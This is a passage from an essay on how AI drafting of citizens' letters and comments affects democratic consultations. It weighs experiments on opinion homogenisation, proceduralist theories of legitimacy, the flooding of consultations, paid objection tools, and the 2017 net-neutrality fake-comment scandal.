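The closest measurement of *f* comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which used a non-political task. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 33% of the time. That would be well over the 9% threshold in the model of 1,001 voters. But people have more reason to hold on to their opinion of a new housing estate than to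 a snap judgement about faces, so the figure for politics may be much lower.

These experiments show a loss of independence, but none shows that people ended up with worse opinions. People disagree about whether social media is good for society, so there is no agreed answer to judge the participants' opinions by. An accurate assistant might move people towards the truth through the same influence. The researchers also made their assistants strongly one-sided, which commercial products mostly avoid. However, *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that an assistant with no overt political line still has to choose which arguments, examples and framings to offer. If a resident asks for reasons to oppose the homes and the assistant suggests traffic and flooding, the resident may never think of the bats.

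### Do texts become more alike?

The best evidence on similarity comes from a set of British experiments. In the main one, reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own text in 63% of cases. About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs.

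The AI-assisted paragraphs were significantly more alike than the human ones on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated. They were also 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most of the levelling came from people whose own writing sounded unsure. They gained about 18 points of confidence, while people who already sounded sure gained about three. All three models changed the text in the same direction on nearly every measure, so switching models would do little to restore variety.

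This study examines how texts come across to readers, and texts can sound alike without their writers making the same mistakes. Two residents may send equally polished letters that disagree about everything. The more direct problem for a council is that confident letters from unsure people make opinion look stronger than it is. An officer who reads several hundred of them may conclude that the whole street is adamant when much of it is only mildly worried.

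The effect was about half as large when the model worked from a full paragraph as when it worked from a rating or bullet points, so residents who write a draft first and then ask a chatbot to improve it should lose less of their view. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Training a system to pick the least distorted version cut the extra extremity by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%. Companies that want people to like their writing tools therefore have little reason to train them this way.

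Some of the similarity may also be in what people argue. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative, by about enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. The change was concentrated among people who commented rarely, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI assistance.

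Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the posts they replied to. This softened disagreement between opponents but strengthened agreement between allies, and the second effect was larger. A reply that mostly repeats the original post adds little information, even if it is fluent. Wang and colleagues can only estimate which comments involved AI. Other things also changed after November 2022, though the researchers' tests make the midterm elections and a general rise in polarisation unlikely explanations for the results.

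### Better arguments, or arguments that seem better

The same studies contain the best evidence that AI helps. Readers in the British experiments rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points higher for informativeness and 9.5 points higher for clarity, and the weakest writers gained the most. If clear letters lead officials to understand objections they would otherwise have skimmed, the council learns more. Wang and colleagues also found that discussion became less hostile after ChatGPT's release, even among comments people had apparently written themselves. People who would have left a more hostile discussion may then stay and share what they know.

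Readers in these studies judged how informative a paragraph was without checking any facts, so a chatbot can make a paragraph seem more informative by adding a statistic, whether true or invented. When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to another 7,996 people, the AI-assisted ones moved opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones on a 100-point scale, and by 2.9 points more where AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer. Where AI had changed that impression little, AI-assisted text was no more persuasive than human text. Some of the added persuasiveness therefore seems to come from how the writer appears, which is poor evidence about a junction.

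Furlanis and Cerovac (2025), in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*, offer a useful way to weigh these effects. They take from John Stuart Mill the idea that good government depends both on citizens' abilities and on how well institutions organise them. A chatbot that helps a shy parent explain what she saw lets institutions make better use of the abilities she already has. If she then stops working out arguments for herself, those abilities may decline. Furlanis and Cerovac recommend more cooperation with AI, provided that it strengthens people's judgement and does not encourage blind deference. We have better evidence on what people write in a single session than on what happens to their judgement over years, so we cannot yet tell whether the gain or the loss is larger.

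### Count sources, not letters

A council cannot ensure that residents form their views independently, but it can avoid mistaking one source for many. The officer on Mill Lane can sort the 900 letters by claim and ask where each claim came from. If 200 letters mention a flood in 1998 and none gives a source, the officer has one claim to check and should not treat the number of letters as evidence that it is true.

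If 40 parents each describe a near miss they saw themselves, on different mornings, the council has 40 reports, even if the same chatbot worded every letter. It has only one report if they all repeat the same neighbour's story, even in handwritten letters. Consultation forms can help separate first-hand accounts from repeated ones by asking "What have you seen, and when?" before asking for an opinion, since only the respondent can supply a true answer.

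## Apply the proceduralist account

When 40 parents repeat one neighbour's story about a near miss, the officer has one report to check, but all 40 want a say in what happens on Mill Lane. On the proceduralist account, their claim to a say does not depend on knowing anything new. AI drafting is a problem on this account only if it makes the procedure less equal.

### Why a fair procedure might be enough

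In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that when people disagree about what the law should be but need a common decision, each has a right to take part in making it on equal terms. He calls this "the right of rights". Majority decision respects this right because it favours no option in advance and gives each person's opinion the greatest weight compatible with giving everyone's equal weight. A resident whose side loses can think the council made a mistake and still accept that it had the right to decide.

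Waldron thinks there are limits to what a majority may do. People need free speech and freedom of association, and he thinks some rights matter so much that no majority could bind people in a community that ignored those rights.

Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, adds that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which he calls public equality. Because residents disagree about which housing policy is fairest, a council can demonstrate public equality by giving everyone an equal say, but not by choosing the fairest policy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano thinks people have a claim to an equal say because they have interests in correcting for other people's biases, in feeling at home in their society and in having others treat them as moral equals.

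*Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) argues that democracy matters because it is part of a society in which nobody is anyone else's superior. If everyone has the same opportunity to influence a law, people can obey it without obeying a superior. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2023) uses the same idea to explain what is wrong with corruption. Only the opportunity has to be equal, so a resident who wins the committee over with a good speech has not wronged the neighbours who stayed at home. Critics point out that elected representatives have far more influence than their voters. But voters choose their councillors and can remove them, whereas nobody on Mill Lane chose the consultant who fills the council's inbox.

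### Fairness in the inquiry before the vote

Fabienne Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, applies fairness to how people find things out as well as to how they vote. Peter drops Estlund's test of how well a procedure tends to reach correct decisions, because people with different values may share no standard of correctness. On her view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that was fair both politically and as an inquiry. For the second kind of fairness she borrows four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino proposed for science:

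- **Public forums for criticism.** Residents can question the transport assessment where the council considers it, not only in a letter to the local paper.
- **Uptake on both sides.** The developer responds to objections, and the objectors respond to the developer's answers.
- **Public standards.** Everyone can find out what would count as evidence that the junction is unsafe, and can challenge those standards too.
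- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Wealth and position do not make anyone's claims more credible, though expertise may.

These conditions apply from the fact-gathering stage onwards. If a council lets residents comment only after it has settled on 40 homes and one junction, it may consult them equally but on the wrong questions.

### Seeing the government as one's own

The constitutional scholar Robert Post (2000), in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Democracy*, asks what taking part in public discourse does for the speaker. He imagines a Black citizen of the American South in the 1950s whom white voters outvote on every issue. Even with a vote, this citizen would not experience the state as a democracy, because nothing it did would be connected to his views. Post therefore sets two conditions for legitimacy. The public must have a warranted belief that the state responds to public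 opinion, and every citizen must be free to help form that opinion.

Citizens who take part in this way can come to embrace the government's decisions as their own, and Post regards this "sense of authorship" as the source of all democratic legitimacy. The word "warranted" distinguishes it from mere acceptance, which a clever government might produce without deserving it. If a council sends every resident a warm AI-written reply and reads none of their letters, residents may feel that it listened, but their belief is unwarranted.

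### Indifference to wording

On most of these views, it does not matter who worded a text. Waldron bases the right to participate on confidence that ordinary people can think responsibly about their own and others' interests, but he does not require them to prove it each time they use the right. Kolodny asks whether one person has more opportunity than another, and a resident who sends one letter written with a chatbot has no more than a resident who writes one by hand. For Post, citizens author a decision by helping to form the opinion behind it, which they can do in words they did not write.

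Peter's view gives the most weight to human authorship because it requires uptake in both directions, with each side considering what the other says. A letter that software sends without review can criticise the developer's plan, but nobody behind it is ready to consider the developer's answer. A few such letters do little harm. If they make up most of a consultation, the council has collected criticisms without holding an inquiry.

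In his lecture, Post contrasts the German constitutional court's view, that a speaker can usually change the form of a thought without harming it, with an American tendency to believe that every expression has a unique meaning. If the German court is right, a chatbot can usually reword a resident's notes without harming her ideas. On the American view, the rewording may change what she said. But the American view also counts against a ban on AI wording, since Post thinks rules about the manner of public speech interfere with citizens' freedom to decide together what kind of society to be. The resident is the best judge of whether the new words are still hers.

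Wording matters to a proceduralist if it affects how the reader responds. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested language models that decided remedies for US consumer complaints. The models were slightly but reliably more generous to complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people. A larger problem was that rewording a complaint often changed the sum of money awarded. A council that uses a model to sort its letters could therefore give residents unequal hearings without anyone intending it.

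### AI help as an equaliser

Writing a good planning objection takes an evening, some schooling and confident written English, which residents have in very unequal amounts. Formosa and colleagues call differences in people's capacity to deliberate "argumentative inequality" and think generative AI could partly reduce it. On Kolodny's view, reducing it would directly increase legitimacy, because residents would have more equal opportunities to influence the council.

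Most of the evidence for this comes from complaints and legal disputes, not public consultations. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator from January 2022 to August 2024, and found that AI-assisted writing was somewhat more common in areas with fewer graduates. This is encouraging, because new technology often reaches educated people first. But the study measured where people used AI, not whether it got them a better hearing.

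*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), which analysed Reddit posts by people who had used AI in legal disputes, comes closer to measuring results. Among posts that described a definite consequence, just over two-thirds reported a favourable one, and favourable reports outnumbered adverse ones by about 20 to 1. People who win are probably keener to post about it, and nobody verified the outcomes. The more useful finding is that reported success was lower when the other side had more formal legal representation. AI may help a tenant against a careless landlord more than it helps a resident against a developer with a planning barrister.

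People may need other kinds of help more than they need better letters. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 70,075 comments on 36 proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They split the rules into individual requirements, such as deadlines and emission limits, and used a language model to match comments to the requirements they addressed. Commenters addressed only 684 of 12,243 proposed requirements. The agency revised 69.0% of those that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest, but within any one rule the difference could not be distinguished from chance. The agency revised requirements that drew opposition about as often as those that drew support.

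Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, from differences in who can find the requirement that affects them, understand it and contest it in time. If they are right, a chatbot that tells a resident which paragraph of a 200-page document moves the junction would do more for equality than one that improves her prose.

Access to AI help may itself be unequal. Formosa and colleagues warn that a "technological divide" could leave the benefits with a small group. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, agents running on a stronger model won more for the people they represented. A council can reduce this inequality by offering every resident the same assistant. But the council would then be helping to write objections to its own plans, so residents would have good reason to want someone independent to run the assistant.

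### How flooding takes away a hearing

Suppose the planning office has time to read 300 letters. If 300 residents write one each, the office reads them all. Then a campaign adds 2,700 letters. The office cannot tell these from the residents' letters, so it reads 300 of the 3,000 at random. Each letter now has a 10% chance of being read, and on average the office reads 270 letters from the campaign and 30 from residents, although no resident has done anything differently.

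If the office reads *R* of *L* letters, each letter has an *R*/*L* chance of being read, so every letter the campaign adds slightly lowers the residents' chances.

| Letters the campaign adds | Chance that the office reads a given resident's letter | Residents' letters it reads, on average | Campaign letters it reads, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| 300 | 50% | 150 | 150 |
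| 2,700 | 10% | 30 | 270 |
| 29,700 | 1% | 3 | 297 |

When letters go unread, the arguments in them can be missed too. If five residents mention the bend that hides the junction, the chance that the office reads at least one of their letters is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The campaign can have this effect without lying to or persuading anybody, because even an officer who recognises and discounts every campaign letter has spent nine-tenths of her reading time on them. Post (2011) argues in *Participatory Democracy as a Theory of Free Speech* that public opinion could not confer legitimacy if it were merely the voice of the loudest, and an office that draws letters at random gives the loudest most of its attention.

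Flooding and the equalising effect both arise because writing has become easier. A resident has one position to put to the council, so easier drafting stops adding to her voice after one good letter, whereas a campaign still gains from its two-thousandth. A rule that caps how much attention one person can claim would therefore stop the flood without reducing the resident's gain.

### Draw people, not letters

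The office can apply such a cap by drawing names instead of letters and reading one letter from each person it draws. Suppose 30 real people are behind the campaign's 2,700 letters, with 90 versions each. The draw then includes 330 people, and the office can hear 300 of them, so each person has a 91% chance of being heard. On average, the office reads letters from 273 residents and 27 campaigners, and it is almost certain to read at least one of the five letters about the bend. If the campaign invented all its names, none passes the check and the office reads a letter from every resident.

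The result is different if 2,700 real people each adopted a letter. The office then has 3,000 people to hear, and each has a 10% chance under either method. The 300 residents are no better off, but they can't fairly object to the draw, because the others are entitled to a hearing too. If the council thinks people living near the site should count for more, it can hold a separate draw for them if it announces the rule in advance.

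Software that reads all 3,000 letters would help the officer find the point about the bend, but it would not settle how to count. If it reported that 90% of letters support the homes, the campaign would regain its 90%. The software would have to count people instead of letters, and the office would still need to know who those people are.

A fair draw takes away some privacy, because the office must check that each sender exists and enters only once, which usually means collecting a name, an address and some kind of proof. A tenant whose landlord is selling the land to the developer may prefer to keep quiet, and so may someone with uncertain immigration status. The people who drop out are likely to be those with the least power, so the check can reduce the equality it was meant to restore.

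A council can reduce the harm by having an independent team verify each person and issue a single-use code, so that the planning officer sees the code and the letter but no name. The team can keep senders answerable by forwarding the officer's questions, but this requires a list linking people to their opinions, which someone may leak or demand to see. If the team destroys the list, senders' identities are safe, but nobody can ask them anything.

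Posting the codes to home addresses avoids the need for identity documents, but it misses people without a fixed address, and one code per household gives each member of a family of five a smaller say than a person who lives alone. The office could also reserve 30 of its 300 readings for unverified letters. That would lower each verified person's chance of being read from 91% to 82%, but this loss is small compared with the benefit of hearing from people who are afraid to give their names.

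None of this is worth doing for a consultation that draws 200 letters, because the office can read them all. The case for verification begins when the office receives more letters than its staff can read, and it gets stronger as the excess grows.

### Influence was unequal long before AI

Companies have long hired lawyers, lobbyists and professional writers, while most residents write their own letters in their spare time. Fan and Yao cite research by Yackee and Yackee, who found that business commenters influenced the content of US federal rules and other commenters did not. If democracies were legitimate despite this, it is hard to see why a cheaper way of writing letters would undermine that legitimacy.

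The objection succeeds against bans. A council that rejects AI-drafted letters but accepts a solicitor's leaves the old advantage in place and removes the cheapest remedy for it. However, the evidence on how much professional help achieves is less clear than the objection assumes. In Fan and Yao's data, changes to a requirement were more likely to be merely editorial when most commenters were organisations. Fan and Yao had to guess which comments came from organisations from the comments' titles.

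More inequality may still be harmful. Christiano argues that collective decisions need to be insulated from the distribution of wealth because they are otherwise likely to neglect collective interests. Many democracies limit campaign spending for this reason, even though nobody expects the limits to make rich and poor equally influential. In *Democracy and Equality*, Post instead argues that democracy requires equality of democratic agency, which is different from a fair distribution of resources. By this standard, a company may hire a better writer than the residents can afford, but it may not make their participation pointless, which is roughly what happens when their chance of being read falls to 1%.

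AI also lets a single angry resident do the kind of flooding that used to require a large budget. If a hired writer spends 20 minutes on each letter, 2,700 letters take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. A language model can write them in an afternoon or less.

Everyone's equal opportunity to flood the procedure with letters would be worth very little, though a determined proceduralist might welcome it. People would have to send thousands of letters to get the attention that one letter used to get them, and those who did not know this, or thought it dishonest, would not be heard at all. Equal opportunity to influence a decision should not depend on a willingness to overwhelm the procedure.

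### When the account finds a loss of legitimacy

On this account, AI drafting makes a decision less legitimate in any of these conditions:

- Some people get many more chances of a hearing than others by sending more texts, and officials could have prevented this at a reasonable cost in money and privacy.
- Officials treat the number of texts as the number of people, so that one campaign counts as thousands of supporters.
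- Residents cannot find out how the office chooses what to read. Christiano's test requires that people can see their equal treatment, so even a fair draw falls short if the office keeps it secret.
- The rules deny people AI help that they need to take part, while others keep the use of paid professionals.

Christiano holds that a democratic assembly loses its authority when it knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights, and his example of a minor but clear violation is a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. A flooded consultation takes away no one's vote, so permission for the 40 homes would still bind the residents of Mill Lane. But those whose letters went unread would have a justified complaint, and the council should reopen the consultation if it can do so before the vote. The complaint is more serious if officials knew about the flood and kept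 drawing letters at random.

On the proceduralist account, no legitimacy is lost if 3,000 residents each send one letter and have the same chance in a published draw, even if a chatbot worded every letter.

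## Judge AI-drafted letters and comments from citizens

A published draw determines which letters the planning officer opens, but she still has to decide how much weight to give a letter that a chatbot worded. The easiest case is a resident writing on her own behalf rather than as part of a campaign. Even then, the answer depends on what an official can learn from a letter.

### What officials learn from a letter

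From a citizen's letter, an official can learn the writer's position, how strongly she holds it, and sometimes a fact that nobody at the council knew. Letters are a poorer guide than polls to what a whole district thinks, because only some people write. They have been a better guide to how strongly people feel, because writing one took effort, as the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

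According to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, the reason for consulting on planning applications is to gather facts, since local people may know things about an area that the applicant and the case officer do not. Comments can also change the text of a rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) matched public comments on US federal rules with the final rules. Agencies had taken wording directly from 26% of the comments matched to provisions they added and 11% of those matched to provisions they modified. A language model did the labelling, and human reviewers upheld 80% of the direct borrowings they checked.

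AI drafting most weakens letters as evidence of how strongly people feel, and how much this matters depends on who reads them. Longwall points out that planning officers give an issue the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do. Councillors are more influenced by numbers. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, warns surveyors who advise developers that a high count of objections can influence committee members even when the points are weak or repetitive. A large number of easily written letters might therefore affect the committee's vote without changing the officer's report.

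### The Kreps and Kriner experiment

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether elected officials would treat letters written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, differently from letters written by people. Cornell undergraduates wrote emails that took the left-wing or right-wing side on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. According to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, the researchers trained GPT-3 on 12 letters, one for each side of each issue, and generated 100 new ones for each. A program then sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's.

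Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. The gap was statistically significant but small, and it came from only three of the six issues. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate was about four percentage points lower for AI-written emails. On gun control and health care, the rates were virtually identical. On education, AI-written emails got slightly more replies, but the difference could be due to chance.

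Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure credibility, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message. This is sensible, but a reply is weak evidence that a letter had any influence, because an office may send a polite acknowledgement without changing its mind. Legislators also ignored more than four in five emails, both human-written and AI-written.

Students wrote the human-written emails for the experiment, so those were not genuine letters from constituents either. The experiment showed that AI wording did little to give fake constituents away, which is a reason to worry about impersonation. It did not test how officials treat a real resident who uses AI to say what she thinks, though the small gap between the two kinds of email is somewhat reassuring for such a resident.

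Some legislators spotted fakes and explained how when the researchers followed up. They said the letters lacked local detail. In small districts, a legislator could tell from the name alone that no such person lived there. At least one reader became suspicious of an email that began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter".

The two-point gap is not reliable as a current figure, because two things have changed since 2020. Current models rarely make a slip like the single father, so fakes are harder to catch. But legislators had little reason in 2020 to suspect that software had written an email, and now they all do, which makes fakes easier to catch.

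### When officials doubt every letter

If anyone can generate a letter with AI, officials may start to doubt every letter, including those people wrote themselves. Researchers call this a second-order effect of AI because it harms people who never used it. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to give less weight to the volume of text and more to polls and town meetings. The advice about volume is reasonable, but someone who works night shifts can send an email more easily than he can get to a meeting.

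The best-known evidence concerns what citizens expect. In *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy*, Schiff and Schiff describe a June 2023 survey of American adults. Some respondents saw an email to a state legislator about an education funding bill and were told that ChatGPT had written it. Others were also warned that mass AI-generated messages could make politicians doubt whether a human had written to them. A control group saw the same email with no mention of AI. Compared with the control group, people who read the warning expected legislators to pay less attention to emails and emails to have less influence on decisions. They still supported using AI to write to politicians.

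Half of the respondents had never contacted an elected representative, and learning about AI help did not make people more inclined to do so. People who trusted government more or had dealt with it before were less supportive of such help. Schiff and Schiff suggest that these people may want to preserve the influence they already have. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a follow-up survey, also of the public. There is much less evidence on whether officials discount genuine letters, and by how much.

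In the essay *Arguing with the machine*, an elected representative complains that anyone can now produce a 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds, while a conscientious legislator may need hours to check and answer it. The representative does not object to constituents using AI to organise information or tighten a draft, and promises to keep answering serious questions. But the representative refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement, and asks people for their thoughts in their own words.

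The complaint about time is fair, but the representative's list of signs of machine writing is a problem because it includes vocabulary that does not match the named author's education or background. That test would flag a cleaner whose letter reads like a solicitor's, but not a solicitor who used the same chatbot, so it would catch the people who gain most from help with writing.

Discounting letters that seem AI-drafted also does more harm than good when most of them are sincere. Suppose the council receives 100 suspiciously fluent letters about Mill Lane. Residents read and meant 90 of them, and nobody read the other ten before sending them. An officer who sets all 100 aside avoids being misled by ten letters but ignores 90 residents.

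Some authorities have acted on their doubts. Schmitz and colleagues record that officials dismissed consultation responses in batches in two of their cases, one on environmental impact comments in Germany and the other on Japan's national energy plan. Other public bodies have restricted how people can make submissions. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the Irish office, which decides appeals over requests for environmental information, now takes them only by web form or post. Its officials argued that the form's word limit would make submissions easier to scan, but one raised accessibility and the body's duties under equality law, and another noted that people could paste AI text into the form.

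Those were appeals, not contributions to a public debate, but English councils are considering similar measures. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that many are considering a fixed word count, or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud. A word limit seems better for a consultation because it removes most of the padding and hardly restricts a resident with one good point. An interview would show whether someone can explain their letter, but it would put off people who are shy, deaf or unsure of their English.

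A council can also reduce the number of letters without turning anyone away. mySociety argues that when public bodies publish their answers to information requests, other people no longer need to ask. A council could similarly publish a running list of the points residents have raised, with the officer's response to each. A resident who finds her point already on the list could then add her name to it or write about something else.

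### Tools that sell objections

Residents can now object to planning applications without knowing how to prompt a chatbot. Objector, a British service that launched at the end of 2025, analyses an application and ranks the grounds for objecting by their likely impact. According to Pinsent Masons, if it finds valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for a "toolkit" of letters, reports, videos and speeches. According to the Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?*, neighbours can share a £249 version for larger outline schemes. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99.

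Hannah George, co-founder of Objector, told reporters that it "levels the playing field" for people who cannot afford a planning consultant (The Negotiator, *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*). This is a good argument, since a professional objection can cost thousands of pounds and developers have always had consultants. Duck, a land development partner at a solicitors' firm, accepts that such tools reduce the imbalance.

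Planners and planning lawyers mostly complain about the submissions they receive. Duck says officers now commonly receive large numbers of nearly identical letters, full of wide-ranging legal claims that have little to do with the scheme in question. Sebastian Charles, a planning lawyer, worries that councillors could believe AI-written speeches that rely on made-up case law. People who work for developers have an interest in making objections sound worthless, but the worry about invented law is well founded, because English courts have already dealt with fabricated cases in filings.

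A less obvious limitation of Objector is that it sells only objections. A family on the housing waiting list gets no help supporting the 40 homes, and an undecided resident gets a ranked list of reasons to oppose them. A service that set out both sides first would fit the deliberative account much better, though probably fewer people would pay for it.

The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* tell platforms to prompt users to edit the text for personal relevance and remove anything they do not understand. They also forbid invented case law, non-existent local policies and automated mass submissions. A resident who followed the prompts would have adopted her letter and could explain most of it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees information requests in Britain, similarly advises people in *Freedom of information (FOI)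 and artificial intelligence* to check anything the AI mentions that they do not understand.

### What models leave out

A resident who deletes what she does not understand may have little left unless the letter contains something of her own. Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, DOCKETBench, shows why. It covers 558 proposed US federal rules that people had already commented on. They gave each proposal to language models, including GPT-5, and asked how the rule should change. They then compared the models' comments with the real ones by the provisions addressed, the claims made, the framing of the arguments and the writing style.

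The models were much better at sounding like the public than at raising its concerns. Depending on the model, 65% to 82% of the framings and stylistic features in their comments also appeared in real comments on the same rule, but only 18% to 30% of their claims did. Their comments were spread across nearly every provision, while real commenters concentrated on a few.

AI and human commenters also made different kinds of claims. About 60% of the claims by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, were about procedure, compared with 16% of human claims. The model drew on personal experience in 0.8% of its claims and opposed a proposal outright in 5%, compared with 5.8% and 30% for humans. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed least often with labour unions, whose comments were largely about safety.

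Telling a model to write as a union member changed the stance it took but hardly changed the arguments it drew on. Giving models facts and studies from comments on other rules helped more, raising the share of GPT-5's claims that matched real ones from 18% to 25%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information rather than instructions.

The benchmark is a limited guide to citizens' letters because the models wrote alone, with no resident to supply notes or strike out a paragraph, and companies have since released stronger models. A claim that no commenter made may also be a good one that everyone missed. Even so, the results suggest that a resident who types only "object to Mill Lane homes" will get a letter about procedure that reads like a local person's but contains nothing that only a local person would know. She can avoid this by first telling the chatbot what she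 has seen.

### A resident with limited English

Ana lives on Mill Lane. She speaks Portuguese, reads English slowly and has never written to the council. According to the developer's transport assessment, children from the new homes will walk to school along the path behind the allotments. Ana walks her daughter to school and knows that the gate on that path stays locked until nine, when lessons have already started.

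She explains this to a chatbot in Portuguese, adds that she is frightened of more children walking in the road, and asks for a letter to the council in English. Then she asks for a translation back into Portuguese. It says that the path is permanently closed. She corrects that, checks again, and sends the letter under her own name and address. (A friend or a different translation tool would have been a safer check, because the same chatbot may repeat its own misunderstanding.)

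On the deliberative account, Ana has given the council a reason that both the developer and the family on the waiting list could accept. She adopted the letter and can explain it in her own words, which don't have to be English. The council owes her uptake in return, so it should reply in sentences short enough to translate well.

The letter does even better on the epistemic account, because it contains a fact that the transport assessment missed and an officer can check by visiting the gate. For a proceduralist, Ana had a right to be heard that she could not easily use before, and she has used it once, like everyone else. The letter counts in full on all three accounts, so a councillor would be wrong on each of them to discount it because the English is too good for someone like Ana.

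The accounts begin to disagree when one fact in the case changes and the rest stay the same.

| What changes | Deliberative account | Epistemic account | Proceduralist account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana does not read the letter | Her position counts, but the text is not hers until she confirms it | The gate is still worth checking | Counts in full |
| The chatbot chooses the position | Counts if she weighed it and was persuaded | Adds little | Counts in full |
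| She sends fifty versions | One contribution | One report | One hearing, and the other 49 letters may wrong her neighbours |

If Ana sends the English text unread, the council receives a letter saying that the path is permanently closed. An officer who visits in the afternoon finds the gate open and may conclude that Ana made it up. On the epistemic account, she therefore has a practical reason to check the text, but she is not to blame if she doesn't. Her failure to check is more serious on the deliberative account, because she has sent sentences she could not defend or even recognise. But she did tell the chatbot what she thought, so the officer should not throw the letter away. A short message asking "When is the gate locked?" would let her correct the error and make the point her own. A proceduralist would not object to her sending the letter unread, as the council has never made people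 prove that they read what they signed.

In the second variation, Ana asks the chatbot what she should tell the council about Mill Lane. It suggests objecting because of junction capacity, and she reads the letter it drafts, agrees and sends it. The epistemic loss is large because the council hears about a junction its own engineers have already studied and never hears about the gate.

On the deliberative account, it matters whether Ana considered the other side. She might have felt differently if the chatbot had mentioned that some of the 40 homes would be for families in overcrowded flats, and the omission matters a great deal if she lives in such a flat herself. To a proceduralist, her say counts as much as anyone's, wherever she got her opinion. But a proceduralist would worry about the company behind the chatbot, which would have far more influence over Mill Lane than any resident if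 it steered thousands of users the same way.

Under all three accounts, fifty versions of a letter would count as one, but the accounts differ on what is wrong with sending them. On the deliberative account, the 49 extra letters add no new reasons and waste time that an officer could spend considering other people's. On the epistemic account, they do no harm if the officer notices that they all come from Ana, but serious harm if the officer records fifty sightings of a locked gate.

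The proceduralist objection depends on whether the office can read every letter. If it can, no neighbour loses a hearing. But if it can read only 300, picks them at random and receives Ana's fifty along with 299 from other people, it will miss about 42 of the others on average. The office can avoid this by selecting people instead of letters, and the council should keep one of Ana's letters, ideally the one she chooses. Throwing out all fifty would punish her for a belief that is not foolish, given what Duck says about councillors and numbers. Signing them with fifty different names would be false attribution, and the council could no longer treat them as the result of one resident's overenthusiasm.

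A council worried about any of this could invite residents to write in the language they know best and arrange the translation itself. Ana's own account of the gate would then be on file in Portuguese, and if the translation contained "permanently closed", an officer could check the original and see that she never wrote that.

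## Judge AI-drafted campaigns by lobbyists

Ana's fifty letters all carry her own name. A consultant working for the developer could send thousands of letters in other people's names and never tell the council who paid for them. Press reports tend to call such campaigns "AI-generated comments", which conflates AI wording with false attribution and hidden sponsorship. A willing supporter may sign an AI-worded message that a named company openly pays for. Someone with a template and a mailing list can forge a thousand signatures without any AI, and a trade body can secretly fund a letter drive in which every signature is genuine. In the cases below, false attribution and hidden sponsorship cause most of the harm, and AI wording mainly makes them cheaper and harder to spot.

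### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. It received more than 22 million comments. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated them and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

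Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The money went to "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. These firms often used the identities of living or dead people to submit computer-generated comments, according to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*. Three of them, responsible for more than 5.3 million comments, agreed to pay over $4.4 million, Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reports.

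The broadband companies were not penalised. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), investigators found no evidence that the organisers knew directly of the fraud, but found that they had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Law&Crime quotes the attorney general's report, which concluded that the companies' conduct raised "serious concerns" but that the office had not found a breach of New York law.

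A 19-year-old student sent another 7.7 million comments, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. He supported the rules and made up names instead of using those of real people. This inflated the count just as much as false attribution would have.

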